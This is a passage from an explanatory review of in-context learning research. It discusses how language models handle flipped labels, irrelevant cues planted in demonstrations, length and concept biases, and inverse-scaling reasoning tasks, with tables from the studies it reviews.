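In the other experiment, "foo" and "bar" replaced the meaningful labels. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a dataset about whether one text entails another, Google's PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well only with 540 billion. On easier tasks, including sentiment, even small models could do better than chance. Unrelated labels were almost always easier than flipped ones, since the model had no existing meaning to overcome. On one sentiment dataset, text-curie-001,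 a medium-sized OpenAI model, scored 74 points higher with unrelated labels than with flipped ones.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges as models get larger. PaLM is the best evidence for this, because its three versions differ only in size. OpenAI's davinci did not follow the flipped labels and text-davinci-002 did, but training may explain as much of that difference as size does. The task also matters, since all the models, even the small ones, moved towards the flipped labels on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. Wei and colleagues could not explain why.

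They also compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, a matched pair of the kind Si and colleagues lacked. Flan-PaLM generally did better when the labels were "foo" and "bar", and its 8-billion-parameter version beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points on average. But with flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Instruction tuning made the model better at learning new labels but also more reliant on the meanings of familiar ones.

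These results are relevant to the digits in the film and restaurant prompt. Since text-davinci-002 learned that "negative" marks praise, it could presumably learn the same about 0, whose meaning is much weaker. But it learned the flipped words from demonstrations of a single intended task, so the results don't show how it would treat a reversed digit when two features compete.

### Recognising a task and learning one

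Pan and colleagues explain the conflicting results by separating two abilities. In task recognition, a model works out from the inputs and the labels which familiar task it is facing, and then does that task as its training prepared it to. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the demonstrations. A model that can only recognise tasks makes no use of which label goes with which input:

$$p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}_{i=1}^{K}\big) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{K}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{K}\big)$$

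The left side has the $K$ demonstrations as input-label pairs, and the right side has only the collection of inputs and the collection of labels. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the demonstrations changes nothing.

To measure recognition alone, Pan and colleagues assigned meaningful labels to the examples at random, as Min and colleagues had. To measure learning alone, they replaced the labels with digits, letters or symbols, changed which one stood for which label from prompt to prompt, and removed every hint about the task from the template. They ran both tests on 16 datasets with GPT-3 models and Meta's OPT and LLaMA models.

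Recognition hardly improved with model size or with more demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) already scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Learning improved with both. With 16 demonstrations and arbitrary labels, davinci and the 66-billion-parameter OPT were as accurate as they were with correct, meaningful labels. The improvement was steeper for sentiment than for natural language inference, which is harder.

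This helps explain the finding of Min and colleagues, since most of their models were small and relied mainly on recognition. But some results still conflict. Davinci lost a lot of accuracy on many tasks when Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", whereas Pan and colleagues found that it learned arbitrary labels well. The two teams used different datasets, templates and labels, any of which could explain the difference.

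Task recognition and task learning may also be less distinct than the experiments suggest. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could connect the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept it already knows, which would make task learning an advanced kind of recognition. In the film and restaurant prompt, for example, a model might recognise the familiar task of judging reviews and use the demonstrations only to find out which digit marks praise. It would then follow sentiment without having weighed it against topic. This would fit text-davinci-002's behaviour, but no experiment has shown that this happened.

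Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities at successive points in training and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model did at in-context learning overall. They also combined two small models using a method that adapted to these abilities, and the combination outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

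### Flipped labels on newer models

Later tests suggest small models can follow flipped labels more readily than the 2023 results implied. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For sentiment, he swapped the labels "POS" and "NEG" in up to eight demonstrations. The table gives accuracy against the true labels on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. A score below 50% means the model followed the flipped labels more often than the true ones.

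| Model | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
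| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meanings of labels in models of this size. His main evidence is an "override rate" of zero in every condition. But he counts a prediction as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. The two always differ, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have a rate of zero.

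The accuracies support a weaker conclusion. Eight flipped demonstrations shifted every model toward the flipped labels, though not enough to reverse most of the models' answers, and accuracy was still falling when the experiment stopped. The base version of Llama 3.1 followed the flipped labels on 62.6% of the sentences. Every prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG, which contradicted the flipped demonstrations, so a model that kept to the usual meanings may have been following the instruction.

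Results for the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B mostly match the PaLM comparison. After eight demonstrations with flipped labels, the base version followed those labels more often than the instruction-tuned one on four of the five two-class datasets, including both sentiment datasets. The exception was MRPC, a paraphrase dataset on which the instruction-tuned version also did worse with correct labels.

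Other experiments found that models learn flipped labels if they get enough examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned them, including non-transformer models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Transformers, the standard design for language models, improved the most as the number of examples grew. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested a model on financial news with three sentiment labels. The model eventually adopted the flipped labels, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

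Whether a model can override the meaning of a label depends on its training and the number of demonstrations as well as its size. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 did so on most SST-2 sentences, while the 175-billion-parameter davinci did no better than guessing on average. Krishna Kumar's largest model has 12 billion parameters, so his results are a poor guide to how the much larger commercial models of 2026 would treat flipped labels.

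## Irrelevant cues planted in the examples

In the film and restaurant prompt, a user could reasonably want the model to classify by either sentiment or topic. But if every positive review in the prompt ends with the word "water", no user would want the model to classify by that word, so a model that labels a negative review positive because of it has made a mistake. Experimenters plant cues like this to see how easily a few demonstrations can draw a model away from the intended task.

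### Adding a trigger to one class

Tang and colleagues ran this experiment on base models, using two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT (1.3 to 13 billion parameters). The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (the SST2 and MR datasets) and product reviews (CR), and to detect offensive posts on social media (OLID).

The researchers chose a target label $c$ and a trigger $s$, a short piece of text irrelevant to the task. They added the trigger to every demonstration with label $c$ and to no others. They then built an anti-shortcut test set by adding the same trigger to test inputs whose correct label was not $c$. For example, "This is a shortcut." might follow every positive review in the prompt but follow a negative review in the test set, such as "Two dull hours and a silly twist." A model that relies on the trigger would label that review "positive" instead of "negative".

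If $D$ and $T$ are the ordinary demonstrations and test set, and $D_s$ and $T_s$ are the versions with the trigger, the cost of the cue is

$$\text{drop} = \text{Acc}(D, T) - \text{Acc}(D_s, T_s)$$

The main experiment used four demonstrations, with the trigger at the end of each text. The trigger was either a single word, which the paper gives as "water" in one place and "movie" in another, or the sentence "This is a shortcut." Few-shot accuracy varies a lot with the choice of demonstrations, so Tang and colleagues ranked prompts on separate data and averaged the results of the ten best.

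Each cell below gives the accuracy without any trigger, followed in brackets by the percentage points lost with the word and with the sentence.

| Dataset | GPT2-base | GPT2-large | OPT-1.3B | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 50.21 (0.21 / 4.10) | 63.32 (51.12 / 48.08) | 90.08 (5.75 / 21.83) | 86.12 (0.82 / 27.36) | 93.51 (8.51 / 23.61) | 96.03 (20.63 / 33.72) |
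| MR | 50.82 (0.89 / 8.19) | 63.46 (41.45 / 52.73) | 83.18 (16.22 / 17.48) | 80.46 (13.65 / 17.39) | 87.52 (12.54 / 20.07) | 91.61 (15.57 / 31.15) |
| CR | 52.38 (2.03 / 42.52) | 60.04 (8.56 / 49.65) | 90.08 (7.78 / 49.76) | 89.28 (3.77 / 58.56) | 89.02 (5.39 / 49.19) | 92.27 (24.39 / 34.58) |
| OLID | – | – | 73.15 (5.43 / 29.23) | 75.11 (3.45 / 20.22) | 77.11 (11.23 / 25.13) | 80.13 (15.17 / 32.18) |

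(The GPT-2 models have no OLID scores because they called every post offensive.)

Every model lost accuracy on every dataset. With the word trigger, GPT2-large's accuracy on MR fell from 63.46% to 22.01%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was giving the trigger's label to most of the reviews. OPT-13B's accuracy on SST2 was 96.03% without a trigger, and it fell by 20.63 points with the word trigger and 33.72 with the sentence trigger. The sentence trigger lowered accuracy more than the word trigger in 21 of the 22 comparisons. Its length may be part of the reason, since repeating a word trigger up to eight times also made the drop larger.

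### Whether the trigger itself does the damage

Accuracy could also fall simply because an odd word makes the demonstrations less useful or the test reviews harder to judge. Tang and colleagues checked both possibilities by putting the trigger only in the demonstrations or only in the test reviews.

When the trigger appeared only in the demonstrations, accuracy on the ordinary test set changed little. The paper reports a difference of under 5 points on all datasets, but its results include a gain of 6.44 points for GPT2-large. The largest loss was 4.92 points. When the trigger appeared only in the test inputs, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The large drops therefore required the trigger in both places, as they would if the models had connected it with a label.

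The altered demonstrations might make a model favour label $c$ for every input, with or without the trigger, and these controls would not reveal it. The ordinary test set contains both labels, so gains on one could hide losses on the other. The anti-shortcut set contains only inputs that should not receive $c$, so the model's score there would still fall.

A general shift towards $c$ could explain only part of the result for OPT-13B. With the trigger sentence in the demonstrations, it still scored about 92.5% on ordinary SST2 reviews. Even if all its errors fell on one of two equally common labels, it would have classified about 85% of the reviews with that label correctly, compared with the 62.3% it scored on the anti-shortcut set. GPT2-large made many more errors to begin with, so by the same calculation, a general shift could account for up to three quarters of its fall on MR with the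 word trigger. Reporting the ordinary test scores separately for each label would have settled this.

Tang and colleagues also hid words in the prompt one at a time and measured how much the model's performance changed. The trigger ranked among the most important words on the anti-shortcut set, which is further evidence that it directly affected the answers.

### Position, number of examples and style

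On SST2, accuracy fell most when the trigger came at the end and least when its position was random. Tang and colleagues conclude that a trigger in a fixed position draws more of the model's attention, and that models give more weight to text near the end of a prompt. The choice of word trigger mattered less. Common words, rare words and strings of letters had similar effects, although symbols lowered GPT2-base's accuracy especially sharply.

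Adding demonstrations weakened the effect of the trigger sentence but did not remove it. In tests on SST2 with two, four, six and eight demonstrations, the three smaller OPT models lost the most accuracy with two, and OPT-13B lost the most with four.

Tang and colleagues got their strangest result from prompts with eight demonstrations, four of them in the target class. Putting the trigger in only one of those four caused a larger drop than putting it in all four, even though a trigger that appears once explains fewer of the labels than the meaning of the text does. They take this as a sign that models are remarkably good at spotting potential shortcuts, but that does not explain why one example should have more influence than four. Perhaps a phrase that appears only once stands out, and the model copies the label that followed it when the phrase returns in the test input, but they did not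 test this.

Planted words look artificial, so Tang and colleagues also used writing style as the cue, rewriting texts to sound like the Bible or Shakespeare. Accuracy again fell noticeably on the anti-shortcut set. A style cue could more easily arise by accident, for instance if someone takes the positive examples from one website and the negative ones from another where people write differently.

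The effect was similar across four prompt templates, including two that used "good" and "bad" as labels. Choosing the demonstrations that scored best on ordinary data did not reduce it either. A user who picks a prompt for its accuracy on data like the demonstrations could therefore choose one with a harmful cue without noticing.

### Whether larger models rely on cues more

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in the prompt, but their results support a narrower claim. The broader conclusion would mean that models become more vulnerable to accidental cues as they get better at the intended tasks.

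With the word trigger, GPT2-base lost an average of 1.04 points and GPT2-large lost 33.71. But GPT2-base scored only 50.21% on SST2 and 50.82% on MR before anyone added a trigger, which is no better than guessing. A model that gives nearly every review the same label will seem immune to a word cue because its answers hardly depend on the input. GPT2-base's score could still fall below 50% on the anti-shortcut set, and with the trigger sentence it did. On CR it lost 42.52 points, compared with 49.65 for GPT2-large.

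The four OPT models make a better comparison, since they belong to one family and all of them could do the tasks. Averaged over the four datasets, the word trigger lowered their scores by 8.8, 5.4, 9.4 and 18.9 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The drop was much larger for the largest model, but it did not rise steadily across the other three. The trigger sentence lowered scores by an average of 29.6, 30.9, 29.5 and 32.9 points, so its effect varied little with size.

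OPT-13B had the largest drop among the OPT models in six of the eight combinations of dataset and trigger. The exceptions were the word trigger on MR, where OPT-1.3B lost slightly more, and the sentence trigger on CR, where OPT-13B had the smallest drop, at 34.58 points compared with 49.19 to 58.56 for the smaller models.

A larger drop also doesn't always mean lower final accuracy. With the word trigger on MR, OPT-13B still classified 76.0% of the reviews correctly, the highest score of the four models, because it had started highest. But on SST2 it scored 75.4%, while the three smaller models scored 84% to 85%.

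The trend reverses for the OPT models when the task is to extract information. Tang and colleagues asked models to find the director's name in a text about a film. They placed a marker on both sides of the director's name in the demonstrations, then put the same marker around an actor's name in the test. With a word as the marker, OPT-13B lost 6.60 points and OPT-1.3B lost 15.60. Their scores without a marker were similar, at 81.65% and 82.94%, so their starting points cannot explain the difference. On a second task, finding the departure date in a travel request, they lost 2.85 and 7.48 points.

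Tang and colleagues say that the scaling trend also holds for extraction. The GPT-2 results support this for directors' names, where the large version lost 44.40 points and the base version lost 16.33, but the OPT results do not. All the drops come from models that were small by 2023 standards, so they are weak evidence about models at commercial scale.

### Grammatical patterns in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

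In *DecodingTrust* (2023), an evaluation of the trustworthiness of OpenAI's models, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used grammatical patterns as cues instead of inserted words. The patterns came from HANS, a dataset that McCoy and colleagues built to expose shortcuts in natural language inference. A sentence pair can show any of these patterns whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis. For example, "The professors knew that the students ran" entails "The students ran", but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail "The tourists shouted".

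Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. To tie a pattern to entailment, the researchers drew eight entailment examples that showed the pattern and eight non-entailment examples from the standard SNLI dataset. To tie it to non-entailment, they drew eight non-entailment examples that showed the pattern and eight entailment examples from SNLI. They repeated this with five random draws of demonstrations. Every test set contained 1,000 entailment and 1,000 non-entailment cases, all showing the pattern, so a model that relied on the pattern alone would give the same answer every time and score 50%.

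The table gives accuracy in per cent, taken from the complete results in the *DecodingTrust Appendices*. "None" means the prompt had an instruction but no demonstrations.

| Pattern | GPT-3.5, none | GPT-3.5, tied to entailment | GPT-3.5, tied to non-entailment | GPT-4, none | GPT-4, tied to entailment | GPT-4, tied to non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 100 | 97 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
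| Relative clause, shared words | 90 | 96 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Relative clause, shared word sequence | 91 | 83 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 89 | 92 | 85 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Clause after a verb like "knew" | 59 | 56 | 78 | 58 | 67 | 51 |
| Adverb like "clearly" | 57 | 54 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 97 |

GPT-3.5 did worse with the demonstrations than without them in seven of twelve cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. This supports the researchers' conclusion that GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead on this task. They also list passive voice among the patterns that can mislead both models, but GPT-4 scored 100% in every passive condition, and GPT-3.5 lost only three to five points.

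On four of the six patterns, GPT-4's accuracy was perfect or nearly so whichever label the pattern went with. It apparently used neither the pattern nor a second cue in the demonstrations, which makes the result stronger evidence that it can ignore irrelevant cues. The second cue was sentence style, which also matched the label because the examples with the pattern came from HANS, whose sentences are short and formulaic, and the others came from SNLI.

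With the last two patterns, by contrast, both models did better when the pattern went with one label and worse when it went with the other, probably because each model already leaned towards one answer. GPT-3.5 scored 59% on clauses after verbs, with a gap of 81 points between its accuracy on entailment and non-entailment cases, so it nearly always gave the same answer. Tying the pattern to non-entailment raised its score to 78% and narrowed the gap to 30 points. The cue may have counteracted a tendency to answer "entailment".

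GPT-4's worst result looks similar. With no demonstrations, the model scored only 58%, with a gap of 84 points. When demonstrations tied clauses after verbs to non-entailment, its accuracy fell to 51% and the gap rose to 98 points, which means it gave almost every case the same label. Wang, Chen and colleagues call these predictions totally biased, but the cue only slightly strengthened a tendency that was already strong.

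An improvement over the result with no demonstrations is poor evidence that a model ignored the cue. Wang, Chen and colleagues count a model as misled when it does worse than with no demonstrations, and suggest that some cues helped models recognise the features that decide the label. But the demonstrations may instead have taught the task, or the cue may have countered an existing bias. A third condition, with 16 demonstrations in which the cue appeared equally often with both labels, would have separated these explanations. Tang and colleagues had such a baseline because they compared each altered prompt with its ordinary version.

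GPT-4 was more resistant than GPT-3.5 to planted triggers in some experiments, but it generally followed them more readily when the researchers also changed the labels of the demonstrations containing them. Those labels could be predicted from the trigger but not from the meaning of the text, so a model that learned well from the prompt would be expected to use the trigger.

### Length as a cue

Length can correlate with a label without anyone planting it, for example when customers write long complaints and short compliments. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Stephanie Schoch and Yangfeng Ji tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B. For each prompt, they took the eight longest examples of one class and the eight shortest of the other. They sorted the test inputs into six groups by length. A model that had learned the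 cue should classify short inputs more accurately than long ones in the class with short examples, and long inputs more accurately than short ones in the other class.

The models showed this pattern on both HANS and a dataset of paraphrases. Both datasets are meant to be difficult, which may have made the models rely more on length. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, davinci almost always used sentiment rather than length, but it used entailment and hypothesis length about equally often. A model may rely on length mainly when it cannot do the intended task well.

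Schoch and Ji found that models generally began to show a length bias at around eight demonstrations, and that the bias usually grew as the number rose to 32. It grew even though larger prompts had to include less extreme examples, which reduced the difference in length. On HANS, an average difference of about three words was enough to produce some bias.

Tang and colleagues found the opposite for their trigger sentence, which did less damage as they added demonstrations. The kind of cue may explain the difference, since one example is enough to show a model a distinctive sentence, but a model needs several to detect that one class tends to be longer. However, the tasks and most of the models also differed, and neither team tested both cues under the same conditions. Users who add more examples from the same skewed collection may strengthen a cue like length.

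Schoch and Ji also tested whether model size affects the bias, using OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The bias appeared across these sizes but did not consistently rise or fall with size, and it depended on the combination of model and dataset. These results don't support the claim that larger models rely on cues more, though the study did not include OPT-13B, the model that stood out in the trigger experiment. Schoch and Ji expect their results to hold for larger models but had no computing budget to check.

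### Concepts such as food or service

A cue can also be a topic that many different words can express. If every positive demonstration is about food, a model might associate food with praise and misjudge a complaint about a steak, even if no demonstration mentioned steak. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, tested this with GPT-3.5 on reviews of films, shoes, restaurants and other businesses.

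They gave the model eight demonstrations. In the biased prompts, the four that mentioned a concept all had one sentiment, and the four that didn't all had the other. In the balanced prompts, the concept went equally with both. To measure the effect with two labels, they compared accuracy on reviews with and without the concept:

$$\text{bias} = (a_1^{\text{with}} - a_1^{\text{without}}) - (a_0^{\text{with}} - a_0^{\text{without}})$$

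Here $a_1$ is accuracy on positive reviews and $a_0$ is accuracy on negative ones. Suppose that a mention of food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 94% to 96% and lowers it on negative reviews from 93% to 90%. The bias is then $2 - (-3) = 5$ points towards "positive". The subtraction matters because overall accuracy can hide the bias when gains on one label offset losses on the other.

The effects on GPT-3.5 were small. For the concept "food" in a set of restaurant reviews, the bias rose from 0.66 points with balanced prompts to 3.24 with biased ones. For "size" in the shoe reviews, where the biased prompts paired size with negative reviews, the bias went from 0.95 to −2.64. Across all twelve concepts, the bias shifted in the expected direction by about 1.2 points on average. Accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept fell only from 76.80% to 76.42%.

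It is also unclear how consistent the effect was. According to the labels in the results table, the bias moved in the expected direction for nine of the twelve concepts. But the paper's text gives the opposite direction for service in two of the datasets, which would reduce the count to seven. Zhou and colleagues used only three sets of demonstrations per condition, so some of these shifts could easily be due to chance.

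Fine-tuning on biased data had a much larger effect. When Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small classifier, on restaurant reviews in which food appeared only with praise, its bias rose from −0.71 to 14.94 points. They suggest that a prompt contains too few examples to form a strong shortcut. That is plausible for concepts, but it doesn't explain why a sentence that appeared in two of four demonstrations cut OPT-13B's SST2 accuracy by a third. GPT-3.5 may have been less affected because it is a stronger model and its prompts opened with an instruction, which made the task clearer. A concept also takes many forms, so the model has no exact phrase to match.

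GPT-3.5 already had some associations from training. Even with balanced prompts, mentions of style in the shoe reviews produced a bias of 11.58 points, far more than any biased prompt added. Balancing the demonstrations therefore cannot be expected to remove preferences that come from training.

A person's sex can act as a cue in the same way. Wang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict people's incomes from short descriptions, then compared the shares of men and women the models predicted to have high incomes. With 32 demonstrations in which sex and income were correlated, the gap between these shares rose from 3.3 to 12 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and from 10 to 28 for GPT-4. The more capable model shifted more here, but it had been harder to mislead with the grammatical patterns. The two experiments give little reason to expect the same models to be the most easily misled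 by every cue.

### Evidence on newer models

A brief search in October 2026 found no experiment that planted a cue in the demonstrations given to a model from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest recent work is on cues that models learn in training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, and do worse when a familiar structure appears in a different area. The tests included GPT-4o and Llama 4, but the researchers could not confirm that either had trained on the dataset that contains these links, so attributing their results to the links is speculative.

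*Learning the Wrong Lessons* does not cover reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps might help a model identify a trigger as irrelevant to the task. They might also give it more chances to find a pattern in the demonstrations and follow it. The method Tang and colleagues used on OPT needs only a model's answers, so researchers could apply it to current commercial models without access to their weights.

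## Correctly labelled examples that mislead in reasoning tasks

In the film and restaurant prompt, a capable model can recognise both features easily. In a reasoning task, the intended rule may take several steps of calculation, while an accidental pattern in the demonstrations takes none. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners, chosen from 99 submissions. Two of them, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, are reasoning tasks of this kind. Every demonstration in them has the correct label, but the demonstrations as a set are misleading.

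### Judging a bet by its result

Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The intended answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the average result per bet if the person took it many times. For a bet with probability $p$ of winning $w$ dollars and probability $1-p$ of losing $l$ dollars,

$$\text{EV} = p\,w - (1-p)\,l$$

The answer is Y if the bet's expected value is positive and N if it is negative. Each question also states how the bet turned out, which should not affect the answer. But in all ten demonstrations, the person won money when the expected value was positive and lost money when it was negative, so the rule "Y for a win, N for a loss" also fits every label.

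The table shows two of the demonstrations and one test question, with amounts in dollars.

| | Possible loss | Possible win | Expected value | Result | Correct answer | Answer based on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 900 (91%) | 5 (9%) | −818.55 | lost 900 | N | N |
| Demonstration | 5 (30%) | 250 (70%) | +173.50 | won 250 | Y | Y |
| Test question | 50 (94%) | 5 (6%) | −46.70 | won 5 | N | Y |

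For the test question, the expected value of the bet is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = 0.30 − 47.00 = −46.70 dollars. Taking the bet was a mistake, even though the man got lucky and won 5 dollars.

The two rules disagree on the test questions, as sentiment and topic did in the experiment by Si and colleagues, so a model's accuracy is its h-accuracy for expected value. Here, though, the prompt gives some guidance about the task by asking whether the person made "the right decision". People seem to find that wording clear enough, since crowd workers agreed with the official answers on every question in a sample of at least 50.

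The pattern could also arise by accident more easily than a planted trigger. If each of ten bets had a 90% chance of turning out as its expected value suggested, all ten would do so about 35% of the time.

### Accuracy by model family and size

The contest tested several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and unreleased models from Anthropic. On Hindsight Neglect, the smallest models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell below that level at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, roughly the amount used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher. The decline was strong for the DeepMind and Anthropic models, but OPT and a fine-tuned series of GPT-3 models showed some signs of recovering at larger sizes. The downward trend, like the claim that larger models rely more on planted triggers, therefore did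 not hold equally well for every family.

GPT-4 did well, but McKenzie and colleagues took that result from OpenAI and could not tell whether OpenAI had trained that version on human feedback. The result therefore doesn't show whether size or further training made the difference.

Their explanation for the decline is that small models can neither do the task nor pick up the accidental pattern, so they answer roughly at random. Larger models can use the pattern, which makes them consistently wrong. A model that could reliably calculate expected values might do well again.

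Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found this recovery in Google's PaLM. They ran all eleven prize tasks on versions of PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest version took about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell as the models grew and then rose again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Accuracy still fell with size on four tasks and improved throughout on one.

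The table gives PaLM's accuracy on Hindsight Neglect in per cent. For the second row, the researchers put one solved problem before the standard prompt. This problem had its own ten demonstrations, a final question and the correct answer. For the third row, they used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved problem also included written reasoning and the model had to write out its own reasoning before answering.

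| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| One solved problem added | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| Solved problem with written reasoning | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.0%, which is far too low for guessing. With 315 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 2.8 points, so this model must have followed the result of the bet on most questions. The scores of 46.7% and 44.8% are both close to chance, but probably for different reasons. The 62-billion-parameter model reached 90.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that it could already apply the intended rule some of the time. The smallest model stayed near 50% with every prompt. It was also trained on only 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the change in score from the smallest model to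 the next reflects more than size.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the task contains an easier "distractor task", understanding how the bet turned out. They propose that mid-sized models can do only this easier task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one. They call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it. They add that measuring performance on the distractor task alone would not be enough to test it, since the ability to do that task might help a model with the real one as well as interfere with it.

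The written-reasoning results suggest that models may follow the result of the bet more because the expected value is hard to calculate than because of any preference for results. Without written reasoning, a model has to calculate the expected value while predicting a single token, whereas the result is given in the question. Writing out the steps makes the intended rule easier to apply. The same uncertainty applies to davinci's low scores for entailment.

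### What the added example did

The solved problem in the second row is a disambiguating example because the result of its final question differs from the expected value. The 62-billion-parameter model improved by 16.5 points, but the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 20.0% to 14.0%. When the researchers chose a solved problem at random for each test question instead of always using the same one, the smaller model scored 21.3%, about the same as with no solved problem.

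Wei and colleagues conclude that even one demonstration is very effective at steering models away from distractor tasks. This is reasonable for the four tasks on which performance had still been getting worse with model size, since the largest model improved on all four. It doesn't hold for the 8-billion-parameter model on Hindsight Neglect, perhaps because the other 20 bets in the prompt still fitted the result rule.

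It is also unclear whether mid-sized models learn the result rule from the demonstrations. They might tend to judge decisions by their results whatever the demonstrations contain, and the errors would then come from a feature bias, not a spurious cue. Accuracy on the standard prompts cannot separate these explanations because every one of those prompts contains the pattern. One could test this with a prompt of ten correctly labelled bets in which the result disagrees with the expected value half the time. If a model still followed the result, the pattern in the original demonstrations could not be the main cause.

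### Repetitive Algebra

Repetitive Algebra gives a model ten solved equations and then a new one. The first nine all have the answer 39, and the tenth has the answer 35. The new equation might be $-11 = c + (-50)$. The correct value of $c$ is 39, and the model chooses between 39 and 35.

A model can score well without doing any algebra by copying the most common answer, though copying the most recent one will give a wrong answer. In the example that McKenzie and colleagues print, the ninth demonstration is the same equation as the test question with the letter $a$ in place of $c$, so copying its answer would also work.

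Results varied much more between model families than they did on Hindsight Neglect. The original GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic models got worse with size, while OPT and the fine-tuned GPT-3 series mostly improved or recovered. Two versions of GPT-4 were nearly perfect. PaLM improved with each increase in size, from 22.0% with 1 billion parameters to 39.9%, 44.6% and then 90.6% with 540 billion.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that accuracy would fall with model size if small models copied the most common answer and larger ones copied the most recent. PaLM does not fit this account, since its smallest version chose 35 on 78% of the questions, as if it were already copying the most recent answer. In the printed example, the tenth demonstration and the new question share the letter $c$, while the first nine demonstrations use $a$, so a model that matched letters would also choose 35. The task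 is therefore a poor test of which feature of the demonstrations a model follows.

Written reasoning did not reliably help here. PaLM's largest version scored 79.3% with one solved problem added, but 64.5% when that problem included reasoning. The scores are not fully comparable, because the model had to generate its full answer when it wrote out its reasoning, while the method without reasoning only compared the probabilities of the two options.

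### The same tasks on reasoning models

By 2025, both tasks had become easy for some commercial models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how long the models reasoned before answering, using token budgets for Claude and the low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's models, and also tested Claude with extended reasoning off. On both tasks, most of the models were near-perfect, and accuracy hardly changed with the amount of reasoning.

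This is good evidence that these models can do the two tasks, but weaker evidence that they ignore accidental patterns in general. The questions and answers had been public for about two years when the models came out, so the training data may have included them or papers that explain the trick. Even a model that had never seen them might calculate expected values so easily that using the result of the bet would give it no advantage. A better test would combine a new accidental pattern with an intended rule that is still difficult for current models.

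Other tasks by Gema and colleagues show that irrelevant information can still affect reasoning models. In one, they mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer. The distraction was in the question, not in any demonstrations.

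Correctly labelled examples can weaken a model's reliance on a misleading feature as well as create it. They weakened it in another task, when models predicted students' grades. Without demonstrations, longer reasoning led several models away from sensible predictors and towards plausible but wrong ones, and all the models gave too much weight to sleep and stress. A few demonstrations largely corrected this, although o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning.

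### When the answer is always (A)

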